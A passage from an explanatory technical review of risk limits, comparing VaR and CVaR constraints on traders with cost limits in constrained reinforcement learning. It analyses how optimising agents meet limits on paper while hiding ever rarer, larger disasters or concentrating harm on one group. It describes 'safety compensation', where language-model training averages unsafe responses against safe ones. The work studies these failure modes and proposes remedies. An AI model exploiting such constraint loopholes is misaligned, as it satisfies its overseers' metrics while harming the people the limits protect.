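Here $L$ is the loss, $a$ is a trial threshold, and $(L-a)^{+}$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The threshold that gives the minimum is the VaR. Replacing the expectation with an average over sampled outcomes often turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

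The formula also makes it easy to see what a CVaR limit permits. Take a cap of 10 on the worst 5% of runs, and an agent that loses 500 once in 1,000 runs and nothing otherwise. The best threshold is $a=0$, and the CVaR is $500 \times 0.001 / 0.05 = 10$. The agent passes. An agent that loses 50,000 once in 100,000 runs passes too, because $50{,}000 \times 0.00001 / 0.05$ is also 10. In general, if an agent loses $S$ with probability $q$ of at most 5%, and nothing otherwise, the limit requires only that

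$$q \times S \le 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$$

The cap bounds probability times size, so making a disaster ten times rarer allows it to be ten times larger.

Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for a related limit, $\mathbb{E}[(D-c_{\max})^{+}]\le\beta$, which caps the average excess over a fixed threshold across all runs. Here $D$ is the total cost of a run and $c_{\max}$ is the cost threshold. Setting $a=c_{\max}$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that this limit also keeps the CVaR at or below $c_{\max}+\beta/p$, which is 35 for a threshold of 25, a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a $p$ of 5%. But this limit too allows larger excesses if they are rarer, since an excess of 500 in one run out of 1,000 uses up the same 0.5 as an excess of 50,000 in one out of 100,000.

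Rare losses are also hard to measure. If a tester simulates 10,000 runs of the agent that loses 50,000 once in 100,000 runs, the loss has a 90% chance of never occurring, and the estimated CVaR is then zero. If it occurs once, the estimate is 100. Neither estimate is close to the true value of 10, and an agent selected for passing this test would usually pass even if its rare loss were far larger.

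### Traders who leave the worst outcomes uninsured

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational trader does under a VaR limit. Their trader invests in stocks and bonds to maximise the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date, where utility measures how much the trader values each amount of wealth. The trader is risk-averse, so losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining one raises it. The VaR limit is a chance constraint that allows wealth to end below a floor, such as 90% of its starting value, with probability at most $p$.

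The solution depends on what insurance costs. A state price is the price today of a payment in one particular outcome, relative to the probability of that outcome. State prices are highest in crashes, when money is scarce. The trader's best policy divides the possible outcomes into three groups:

- In good outcomes, the trader's wealth stays above the floor and varies with the market, as it would without a limit.
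- In moderately bad outcomes, the trader buys enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor.
- In the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly $p$, the trader buys no insurance.

To use the whole allowance, the trader has to leave some outcomes uninsured, and leaving crashes uninsured saves the most money because they cost the most to insure. The choice of outcomes depends only on $p$ and state prices, so cautious and bold traders leave the same ones uninsured.

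The limit makes large losses less frequent, but it also makes them bigger. The trader pays for insurance against moderately bad outcomes, which leaves less wealth in all the others, including the worst ones, which are uninsured. In the numerical cases that Basak and Shapiro report, losses in these worst outcomes, which regulators worry about most, were only 1% to 10% larger than an unconstrained trader's.

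The trader also behaves differently before the final date. If the market falls far enough that wealth could realistically finish below the floor, the trader may hold more stock than an unconstrained trader would, hoping for a recovery that brings wealth back to the floor. If the market falls so far that the floor is out of reach, this extra risk-taking fades.

Basak and Shapiro propose instead capping the present value of the shortfall below the floor. Larger losses then use up more of the allowance, and losses in a crash use up even more because state prices are high then. Under this rule, the trader partly insures against the worst outcomes, and loses less in them and never holds more stock than an unconstrained trader would. Across their cases, losses in the worst outcomes under the VaR limit ranged from 101% to 1,605% of those under their cap. The ratio depends heavily on how tight their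 cap is, and at the low end some caps were too loose to affect the trader.

Later work found that the result depends on the market model and on how often the limit applies. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg studied a whole market containing such traders and found that VaR limits tend to reduce volatility but sometimes raise the probability of extreme losses. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps, which pushed the investor towards insuring every outcome and so eased the problem.

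Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, objected that the earlier models were static or dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the trader would later want to abandon the original plan. They found that the concerns about larger risks and extreme losses no longer apply in their dynamically consistent model. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis, reached a similar conclusion with limits that apply at the start and again at an intermediate date. But Basak and Shapiro reported that their trader's policy keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly. So both the number of checks and what the limit measures at each one matter.

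### How an agent can sell ever rarer disasters

Basak and Shapiro's trader dislikes large losses, so its losses stay finite even where the limit does not restrict them. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) proved that a CVaR limit has no effect on the utility an agent can achieve if it is nearly insensitive to extreme losses.

They describe the agent with an S-shaped utility function, based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Beyond some point, each additional dollar of loss matters less to the agent than the one before. This can be rational, since a trader who ruins a bank loses a job and a reputation however many billions the bank loses. The theorem requires that the pain of a loss $S$ eventually grows more slowly than some power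 $S^{\eta}$ with $\eta$ below 1, such as the square root.

The proof uses a payoff with only two levels. The agent gains $g$ in almost every outcome and loses $S$ in a disaster with probability $\varepsilon$, which is smaller than $p$. The disaster falls in the outcomes with the highest state prices. Suppose the limit is again an average loss of at most $K=10$ over the worst 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes consist of the disaster and some cases in which the agent gains $g$, so the limit requires

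$$\frac{\varepsilon S-(p-\varepsilon)\,g}{p}\le K$$

The agent makes $S$ as large as this allows. With a gain of 100 and a disaster probability of 0.1%, the largest permitted loss is 5,400. This is more than ten times the loss of 500 in the earlier example because, in another form of pooling, the agent's gains in the rest of the worst 5% now offset the disaster.

As the disaster becomes rarer, the permitted loss grows almost in proportion. The table shows this for one agent whose utility is $\sqrt{x}$ for a gain $x$ and $-2\sqrt{x}$ for a loss $x$. The last column shows the average squared loss, which gives more weight to larger losses.

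| Disaster probability | Loss in the disaster | Average loss over the worst 5% | Agent's expected utility | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,400 | 10 | 9.84 | 29,160 |
| 0.01% | 54,900 | 10 | 9.95 | 301,401 |
| 0.001% | 549,900 | 10 | 9.99 | 3,023,900 |

As the disaster becomes rarer, the agent's expected utility rises towards 10, the utility of a certain gain of 100. Making the disaster a hundred times rarer multiplies the loss by about a hundred but the utility lost by only about ten. The disaster's contribution to expected utility therefore shrinks towards zero, while the CVaR stays at exactly 10.

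The agent also has to pay for its gain of 100, and it does so by selling the promise to pay out in a disaster. If buyers paid only the probability times the size of the payout, the promise would raise between 5.4 and 5.5 in every row of the table. But people pay extra for protection against crashes. Let $m$ be the ratio of the market price to this actuarially fair price. If the agent starts with no money and interest is zero, the sale covers the cost of the gain when

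$$m\ge\frac{g}{p\,(g+K)}$$

For a gain of 100 this is about 18.2. In the theorem, state prices rise without limit in the worst outcomes, so a rare enough disaster always sells for the required multiple. By repeating the construction with larger gains, the agent can get as close as it likes to the highest value its utility function allows, just as it could without the CVaR limit. A VaR limit is even easier to satisfy, because it ignores any disaster with a probability below $p$.

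### How realistic is the market in the theorem?

The theorem assumes that state prices have no upper bound and that the market is complete, meaning the agent can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price and in any quantity. Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that a complete market is an idealisation and that real losses would be very bad rather than infinitely bad. The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the agent's budget doesn't limit it in this market either. Even with no starting money, the agent could reach any utility below the maximum.

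The disasters involved can be implausibly large. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, $m$ rises slowly as outcomes become rarer. With a one-year horizon and a market price of risk of 0.4, the value Basak and Shapiro use in their numerical cases, $m$ reaches 18.2 only for a disaster with a probability of about one in 8 trillion. To gain 100, the agent would have to promise to pay about 40 trillion if that disaster happened, and no buyer would believe the promise.

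Whether a CVaR limit fails in practice depends on whether actual markets pay enough for less remote disasters. Armstrong and Brigo (2020) showed in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* that the limit can fail even when state prices are bounded. In a complete market, a CVaR limit on the worst share $p$ of outcomes fails against the most reckless agents if and only if state prices can reach $1/p$, which is 20 times the fair price for a limit on the worst 5%.

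They also tested prices from a real, incomplete market. For each trading day in one week of February 2014, they took the buying and selling prices of S&P 500 index options that expired in March, and looked for portfolios that cost nothing, had a CVaR of zero or less, and could still make a profit. They found some on every day, even when the CVaR averaged over less than the worst 0.4% of outcomes. A limit on the worst 1% or 5% would also have failed, because averaging over more of the worst outcomes never raises the CVaR.

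This is stronger evidence than the theorem, but it depends on the probabilities the researchers assumed. They used two statistical models of the index, one fitted to past returns and the other to option prices. Repeating the simulation with the first model sometimes changed the result a lot. On 10 February, the smallest share for which the limit failed was below 0.01% in one run and 0.19% in the other. The method also assumes that an investor can buy any quantity at the quoted price. In a market with only normally distributed assets and no options, Armstrong and Brigo found that a 1% CVaR limit would fail only if returns were unrealistically high for the risk. The problem therefore seems to require something like options, which let the agent shape its losses.

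### Three replies

Armstrong and Brigo attribute the problem to the fact that CVaR scales in proportion to the position, a property called positive homogeneity. If an agent doubles its holdings, its CVaR doubles. This seems fair to large and small banks alike, but it also means that a position with zero CVaR still has zero CVaR when doubled. In the example above, a gain of 100 with a 0.1% chance of losing 4,900 instead has a CVaR of zero over the worst 5%. At ten times the size, the agent gains 1,000 or loses 49,000, and the CVaR is still zero. If the original position cost nothing, so does the larger one, and the agent can keep enlarging it without reaching the limit.

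Their 2020 paper proves that a limit based on CVaR, or on any other measure in the same class, becomes completely ineffective against a reckless agent exactly when the market contains a position of this kind. They conclude that regulators should use measures that grow faster than the position does, so that larger institutions face stricter limits relative to their size.

A limit based on a concave utility function has this effect. The risk manager chooses a function that penalises each extra dollar of loss more than the last, such as the squared loss, and caps its average. In the table above, the average squared loss rises about a hundredfold from the first row to the last, so any fixed cap eventually stops the agent. Armstrong and Brigo proved that such limits restrain the agent in the Black–Scholes market. They also proved that in any market with finitely many assets and fixed prices, the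 limits fail completely only if there is a true arbitrage, a chance of profit with no cost and no risk of loss.

Even so, a concave limit doesn't cap the size of a single loss. A limit of 250 on the average squared loss permits a loss of 500 once in 1,000 runs, or 5,000 once in 100,000. This is much stricter than the CVaR limit, which would permit a loss of 50,000 once in 100,000 runs, but the permitted loss still grows as it becomes rarer. Probability times size now shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.05, so selling a rarer disaster brings in less money unless its price rises fast enough to compensate.

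*The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) examined whether checking the limit throughout trading would help. At every moment, a risk manager calculates the VaR or CVaR over a short period ahead, assuming that the trader's holding stays fixed. If the trader can buy only stocks and bonds, this usually caps the amount of stock they can hold. The trader then can't reproduce the two-level payoff, because that could require enormous stock positions shortly before the final date.

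Such a cap exists only if the stock's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) is below a threshold set by the length of the checking period and the share of outcomes in the tail. For a 1% CVaR limit, a 30-day period in a 250-day trading year and no interest, the threshold is about 7.7. The stock in the paper's numerical example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, far below the threshold, so the limit restrains the trader.

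The size of the limit doesn't affect whether there is a cap, but it determines how much stock the trader can hold. In the same example, once the permitted loss exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, a risk-averse manager would have preferred that the trader do nothing.

Repeated checks fail again if the trader can buy options. The trader chooses a payoff that comfortably meets the CVaR limit today. If market moves bring that payoff close to the limit, the trader exchanges it for another that meets the limit comfortably and has the same expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues show that the trader can do this with only finitely many exchanges. They suggest concave-utility limits or stress tests for traders with access to options.

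### Agents that have nobody to sell a disaster to

A warehouse vehicle can't sell the risk of a rare crash. It may save time by driving faster, but the time saved doesn't increase without limit as the crash becomes rarer and more severe. The harm it can do is also limited. If the worst possible crash has a cost of 1,000 and costs are never negative, a CVaR cap of 10 on the worst 5% of runs means this crash can happen in at most one run in 2,000. A designer who knows the maximum harm can therefore turn a CVaR limit into a limit on the probability of the worst case.

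Keeping cost separate from reward also removes some of the pooling of gains and losses in Armstrong and Brigo's construction. Their agent offsets a disaster against its gains in the rest of the worst 5%, so a loss of 5,400 satisfies a cap that would otherwise permit only 500. An agent in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) usually can't do this. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, assume that cost is zero or more at every step, so reward can't reduce it.

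The assumption about utility carries over more easily. An agent that maximises reward under a separate cost limit avoids cost only as far as the limit requires. It can be indifferent between a loss of 500 and a rarer loss of 50,000 without having an S-shaped utility function, and it will choose the rarer loss if that brings slightly more reward. An agent whose episode ends when it crashes resembles the trader whose worst penalty is being fired, because the most it can lose is the reward from the rest of that episode.

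Basak and Shapiro's result about uninsured outcomes also has a close counterpart. Under a whole-run chance constraint, once an agent has exceeded the threshold, further cost doesn't make the run count as any worse. Jiang and colleagues' method makes this explicit by replacing the constraint with deductions from reward. It deducts a one-time amount at the step where the agent's total cost first exceeds the threshold, and a fixed amount at every later step. These deductions add up to the same total no matter when the agent crosses the threshold. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal under these deductions is also optimal under a chance constraint with some permitted probability.

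After an agent's total cost crosses the threshold, nothing it does can change its penalty. If a vehicle's total cost passes 25 halfway through a run, its best policy is to take every shortcut that saves time, however close it comes to people. Under Jiang and colleagues' expected-excess limit, the vehicle still has a reason to be careful, because each further unit of cost reduces its reward by a fixed amount. But it will still come too close to people whenever the time it saves is worth more than the lost reward.

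## Why does the best policy under a limit usually sit at the limit?

A cost limit makes an agent weigh reward against cost much as a penalty does, because any limit that reduces the reward an agent can earn implies a penalty per unit of cost. An agent that optimises perfectly under such a limit will use its whole allowance if it can mix safe and unsafe behaviour freely.

### Two routes through a warehouse

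Suppose a vehicle chooses between two routes at the start of each episode. The safe route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The shortcut has a reward of 10 but passes close to people, so it has a cost of 50. The designer sets a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode.

If the vehicle takes the shortcut with probability $q$, its expected reward is $6+4q$ and its expected cost is $50q$. The limit caps $q$ at 0.5. Since expected reward rises with $q$, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time, for an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 25.

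Raising the limit by 1 would let the vehicle take the shortcut in another 2% of episodes, adding 0.08 to its expected reward. This 0.08 is the multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost at which the vehicle would gain nothing by exceeding the limit, even if the limit weren't enforced. At that rate, the shortcut's cost of 50 carries a penalty of 4, which cancels out its extra reward.

The same reasoning works for more complicated tasks. Suppose a policy leaves some of its allowance unused, and a riskier policy earns more. The agent could raise its expected reward by following the riskier policy in few enough episodes to stay within the limit, so the original policy was not the best one. The best policy can leave part of the allowance unused only if no other policy, however risky, earns more.

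The limit doesn't affect the best policy if the shortcut earns 5 instead of 10, since the vehicle then has no reason to take it, or if the limit is so loose that the vehicle can take the shortcut every time.

| Shortcut's reward | Limit | Share of episodes on the shortcut | Expected reward | Expected cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 50% | 8 | 25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 9.2 | 40 | 0.08 |
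| 10 | 60 | 100% | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 0% | 6 | 0 | 0 |

### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

Let $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$, and let $d$ be the limit. The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$, which can't be negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The objective subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and adds $\lambda$ for each unit below it. For the two routes, it becomes $6+25\lambda+(4-50\lambda)\,q$. The agent does best by always taking the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 0.08 and never taking it when $\lambda$ is above 0.08. At exactly 0.08, every value of $q$ gives 8.

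Let $B(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach for a given multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. It is never lower than the best reward available under the limit, because the multiplier's term never lowers the value of a policy that complies and may raise it. In the example, $B(\lambda)$ falls from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to 8 at $\lambda = 0.08$, then rises again. The minimum, 8, is exactly the best reward under the limit.

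The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the price at which $B$ is lowest. If $B(\lambda^*)$ equals the reward of the best policy $\pi^*$, as it does here, mathematicians say that the problem has zero duality gap. It follows that

$$R(\pi^*)=B(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=R(\pi^*)+\lambda^*\big(d-C(\pi^*)\big)\ \ge\ R(\pi^*)$$

The line starts and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities. This leaves

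$$\lambda^*\big(d-C(\pi^*)\big)=0$$

Either the best policy's expected cost equals the limit, or the Lagrange multiplier on the limit is zero. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, calls this condition complementary slackness. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* notes that economists call the multiplier a shadow price.

### When the result holds

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). If costs can't be negative, a limit of zero fails Slater's condition, but any policy that complies with that limit has an expected cost of exactly zero and so sits at the limit.

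The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs. Each extra unit of allowance is therefore worth at most as much to the agent as the one before.

An agent that can't mix may leave its allowance unused even when the limit restricts it. If the vehicle had to choose one route permanently, it would take the safe one at any limit below 50. But an agent can often mix without choosing at random, for instance by taking the shortcut only in the morning. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that policies without randomness can have zero duality gap when states and actions are continuous. However, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap may remain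 when the agent must plan for uncertainty about how its environment works.

The best policy often needs little mixing. *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011) shows that, under mild conditions, a problem with $m$ limits has an optimal policy that mixes at most $m+1$ deterministic policies, or two when there is one limit. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) similarly shows that each limit adds at most one action to those a deterministic policy would need. Under a single limit, a vehicle could behave predictably everywhere except at one junction, where it sometimes takes the shortcut.

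A limit changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent would otherwise exceed it. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example with a simulated drone. Before each flight, a learning program chose one of six controllers to bring the drone to a height of 1 metre. Fast controllers tracked the target well but overshot it. Always choosing the controller with the smallest expected overshoot gave an average overshoot of 0.44 centimetres, while ignoring overshoot gave about 2 centimetres. No policy can meet a limit on average overshoot below 0.44 centimetres, and a limit above about 2 centimetres has no effect.

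Between those values, the multiplier depended heavily on the limit, rising from 0.11 to 6.04 as Pandit and colleagues tightened the limit from 2 centimetres to 0.5. In the two-route example, the multiplier stays at 0.08 for every limit below 50 because the vehicle has only one way to gain reward by using more of its allowance. The drone program had more options, and tightening the limit ruled out increasingly valuable ones.

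### What an average at the limit says about single episodes

The best policy for the two routes has an expected cost of 25 because half of its episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 50, twice the limit.

The average doesn't show how many episodes exceed the limit. A vehicle that incurs a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and 1 in the rest also averages 25, yet it exceeds the limit almost every time. If an agent's expected cost equals the limit, it will exceed the limit in some episodes unless it incurs exactly 25 in every one.

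A limit on average cost does restrict how often large costs can occur, as long as costs are never negative. By Markov's inequality, at most half of all episodes can cost 50 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 250 or more. The two-route policy reaches the first of these bounds. Half of its episodes cost 50, which is twice the limit, and no compliant policy could incur that cost more often.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, contrast a limit on expected cost over all episodes with a budget that the agent tracks at every step. If 25 were a strict budget for each episode, the vehicle could never take the shortcut, so it would earn 6 and leave the whole allowance unused. Jiang and colleagues point out that to keep every run within a budget, an agent has to take into account what the run has already cost. A limit on expected cost doesn't require this. Each further unit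 of cost carries the same penalty of 0.08 whether the episode has already cost 50 or nothing.

Averages also make compliance harder to test. Suppose an inspector runs the optimal two-route policy for 100 episodes. The measured average will typically differ from the limit of 25 by about 2.5, and it will be above the limit in about 46% of tests, even though the policy complies exactly. A result slightly above or below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the policy's true average is too.

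### Caution in one place pays for violations in another

Pooling also affects who is exposed to violations. Suppose half the vehicle's episodes are during the day and half are at night. The shortcut costs 50 at either time, but adds 4 to the reward during the day and only 2 at night. If the vehicle takes the shortcut in half of its day episodes and half of its night episodes, it earns 7.5 on average. If it always takes the shortcut during the day and never at night, it earns 8.

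Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so the optimum is the one with the higher reward, which puts all the violations on the day shift. The people on that shift encounter the vehicle at twice the limit in every episode, and the safer night shift offsets this in the average. The optimum uses the allowance wherever a unit of cost brings the most reward, and harm to a particular group affects the result only if the cost function or a separate limit reflects it.

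Pandit and colleagues note the same property in their benchmark. Their limit applies to the average over all operating conditions, so the best policy may exceed the limit in some conditions if it stays below the limit in others.

Pooling can hide even more when a safe case can have a negative cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in language model training. In the methods the paper examines, a cost model scores each response, and a score above zero means the response is unsafe. Training requires only that the average score be zero or less. If a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

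One experiment started with a model whose average score was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under a rule that limited only this average didn't make the model safer. Penalising each unsafe response, without giving credit for safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Complementary slackness may explain why the average rule had so little effect. The model started below the limit, where the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the weight on its penalty for unsafe responses, is zero. The constraint therefore doesn't push training to reduce those responses unless the average rises above the limit.

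### Extra-safe rounds that cancel unsafe ones

Pooling can also happen over time, while an agent is still learning. In online optimisation, a program makes a decision in each of $T$ rounds and then finds out how much it lost. Researchers judge it by its regret, which is how much more it lost than the best fixed decision that obeys the constraints would have.

In the standard version, every decision has to satisfy the constraints, and making sure of this can take a lot of computation. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, relaxed this requirement. They allowed the program to violate the constraints in some rounds, as long as it satisfied them in the long run:

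$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t)\le 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the decision in round $t$, and $g(x_t)$ is positive when that decision violates the constraint and negative when it is strictly within the limit.

Mahdavi and colleagues first showed that a fixed penalty for violations isn't enough, because either the regret or the total violation may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. Their algorithm adjusts the penalty as it learns. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and its total violation no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average of each per round shrinks towards zero. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) reports that later work kept the same bound on regret and reduced the total violation to an amount that doesn't grow with $T$.

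Even a running total that stays below a fixed bound doesn't prevent frequent violations. Suppose the warehouse vehicle alternates between the shortcut and the safe route, and $g$ is the episode's cost minus the limit of 25. Then $g$ alternates between 25 and −25, and the running total never exceeds 25. After 1,000 episodes the total is zero, although 500 episodes exceeded the limit by 25 each. Adding up only the excesses gives 12,500.

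Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, pointed out this weakness and proposed summing the squares of only the violations, so that safe rounds can't compensate for unsafe ones. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) also uses a measure with this property.

An agent learning a CMDP may swing between unsafe policies that outperform the best safe policy and overly cautious policies that perform poorly, according to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023). In the usual analysis, these errors cancel out in both the performance and safety totals, so an agent can appear to be learning well while repeatedly committing serious violations. Müller and colleagues don't consider this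 safe in practice.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Complementary slackness describes the best policy. A training algorithm may not find that policy, even if it finds the right price.

Primal-dual training, a common method, adjusts the policy and the penalty per unit of cost together. It raises the penalty when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In the two-route example, when the penalty is slightly under 0.08, the vehicle takes the shortcut every time and incurs a cost of 50. The penalty then rises past 0.08, the vehicle switches to the safe route, and the penalty falls again. Over many episodes the average cost approaches 25, but the policy saved when training stops may be one that always takes the shortcut or one that never does.

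Paternain and colleagues argued in 2019 that primal-dual methods converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, showed that these methods don't generally converge to an optimal policy. Its example is a task in which an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region. With the optimal multipliers on the constraints, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is equally good and the multipliers don't determine which one to choose.

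Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on this task for 400,000 short runs. The method met the requirements on average, but it kept switching between policies that weren't optimal individually. Their solution is to train the agent to respond to the multipliers, which set how heavily each constraint counts, and to keep updating them after training. They proved that the resulting behaviour satisfies the limits in the long run and gets close to the best possible reward. The agent still does this by switching between policies, so the guarantee applies to the long-run average and not to each stretch of time.

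Early training may also involve many violations. Pandit and colleagues compared their method with two others that adjust the penalty for violations based on past ones. Both start with a penalty of zero, so they exceed the limit until the penalty has risen enough. In the drone task, this phase took about 10,000 episodes and produced more than half of their total violation.

If the penalty for violations is capped too low, the program keeps exceeding the limit. In a second task, it chose thermostat schedules for a simulated building, with a daily discomfort limit of 10 degree-hours outside the comfort range. The correct penalty multiplier was 0.31. When Pandit and colleagues capped it at 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29, almost three times the limit, because the program gained more from saving energy than it lost to the penalty.

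A trained agent can also stay below its limit for reasons other than caution. It may never have discovered the shortcut, or training may have ended while the penalty for violations was too high. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether agents settle at their limits in practice.

One such experiment uses the multiplier. If the vehicle has learned the best policy for the two routes, raising the limit from 25 to 30 and training it again should increase its expected reward by 0.4. If the reward doesn't rise, either violations bring the vehicle no benefit or training has failed to find that benefit.

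## Do reinforcement learning agents settle at their cost limit?

Some trained agents finish almost exactly at their cost limit, but many finish far below or far above it. Because an agent can end up near the limit by accident, a better test is to change the limit, train again and see whether the final cost changes with it. In most experiments where researchers have done this, the final cost moved with the limit.

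### How training methods pursue a limit

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the cost of each change to the policy before making it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm picks the new policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

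$$C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here $A_C(s,a)$ is the cost advantage, meaning how much more cost follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ than from following the current policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The left side of the first condition estimates the new policy's total cost. The second condition keeps the new policy within a distance $\delta$ of the current one, because the estimate becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge.

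Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$, so it allows large violations. Shperberg and colleagues report that CPO often exceeds its cost limit in practice.

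A more common approach is primal-dual training, which adjusts the multiplier, or price per unit of cost, as the agent learns. PPO-Lagrangian applies it to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. After each batch of episodes, it updates the price $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat C_k-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat C_k$ is the average cost measured in batch $k$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 25 and $\eta=0.01$, an average cost of 35 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.1, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know the right multiplier in advance. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to find a separate multiplier for each vehicle and task, with power consumption as the cost.

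Adding up the updates shows why this method pulls the average cost towards the limit. The "max" can only raise $\lambda$, so after $K$ batches

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat C_k-d\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If the multiplier levels off, the right side shrinks to zero, so the average cost over training can't stay above the limit. If the multiplier also never reaches zero, the two sides are equal and the average approaches the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound of this kind and notes that the bound neither limits how many episodes violate the constraint nor proves that training converges.

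During training, the cost often swings back and forth across the limit instead of settling at it, as in the two-route example. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this by comparing the multiplier to an integral controller, whose output depends on accumulated past errors. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost starts at 35. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to 25, so it is highest just as the violation ends. It then pushes the cost well below 25 and takes many batches under the limit to come back down.

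Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the accumulated one, which makes a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1})\Big),\qquad e_k=\hat C_k-d$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to the trend, so it raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), PPO with a PID multiplier violated the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either of them violated it.

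The PID version needs careful tuning, however. When *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only $K_D$ on a task where a simulated car pushes a box, the average cost ranged from about 35 to 121. Oscillation can also lower reward while the agent still satisfies the constraint. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) found this on tasks whose conditions drift periodically, where some drift frequencies caused sustained oscillation in the multiplier. A PID multiplier recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost reward.

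### Where final costs end up

Most published results come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium (2023). Simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or run while avoiding hazards or staying under a speed limit. An unsafe step typically has a cost of 1, and researchers often set a limit of 25 per episode. In a 1,000-step episode, that allows violations in 2.5% of steps.

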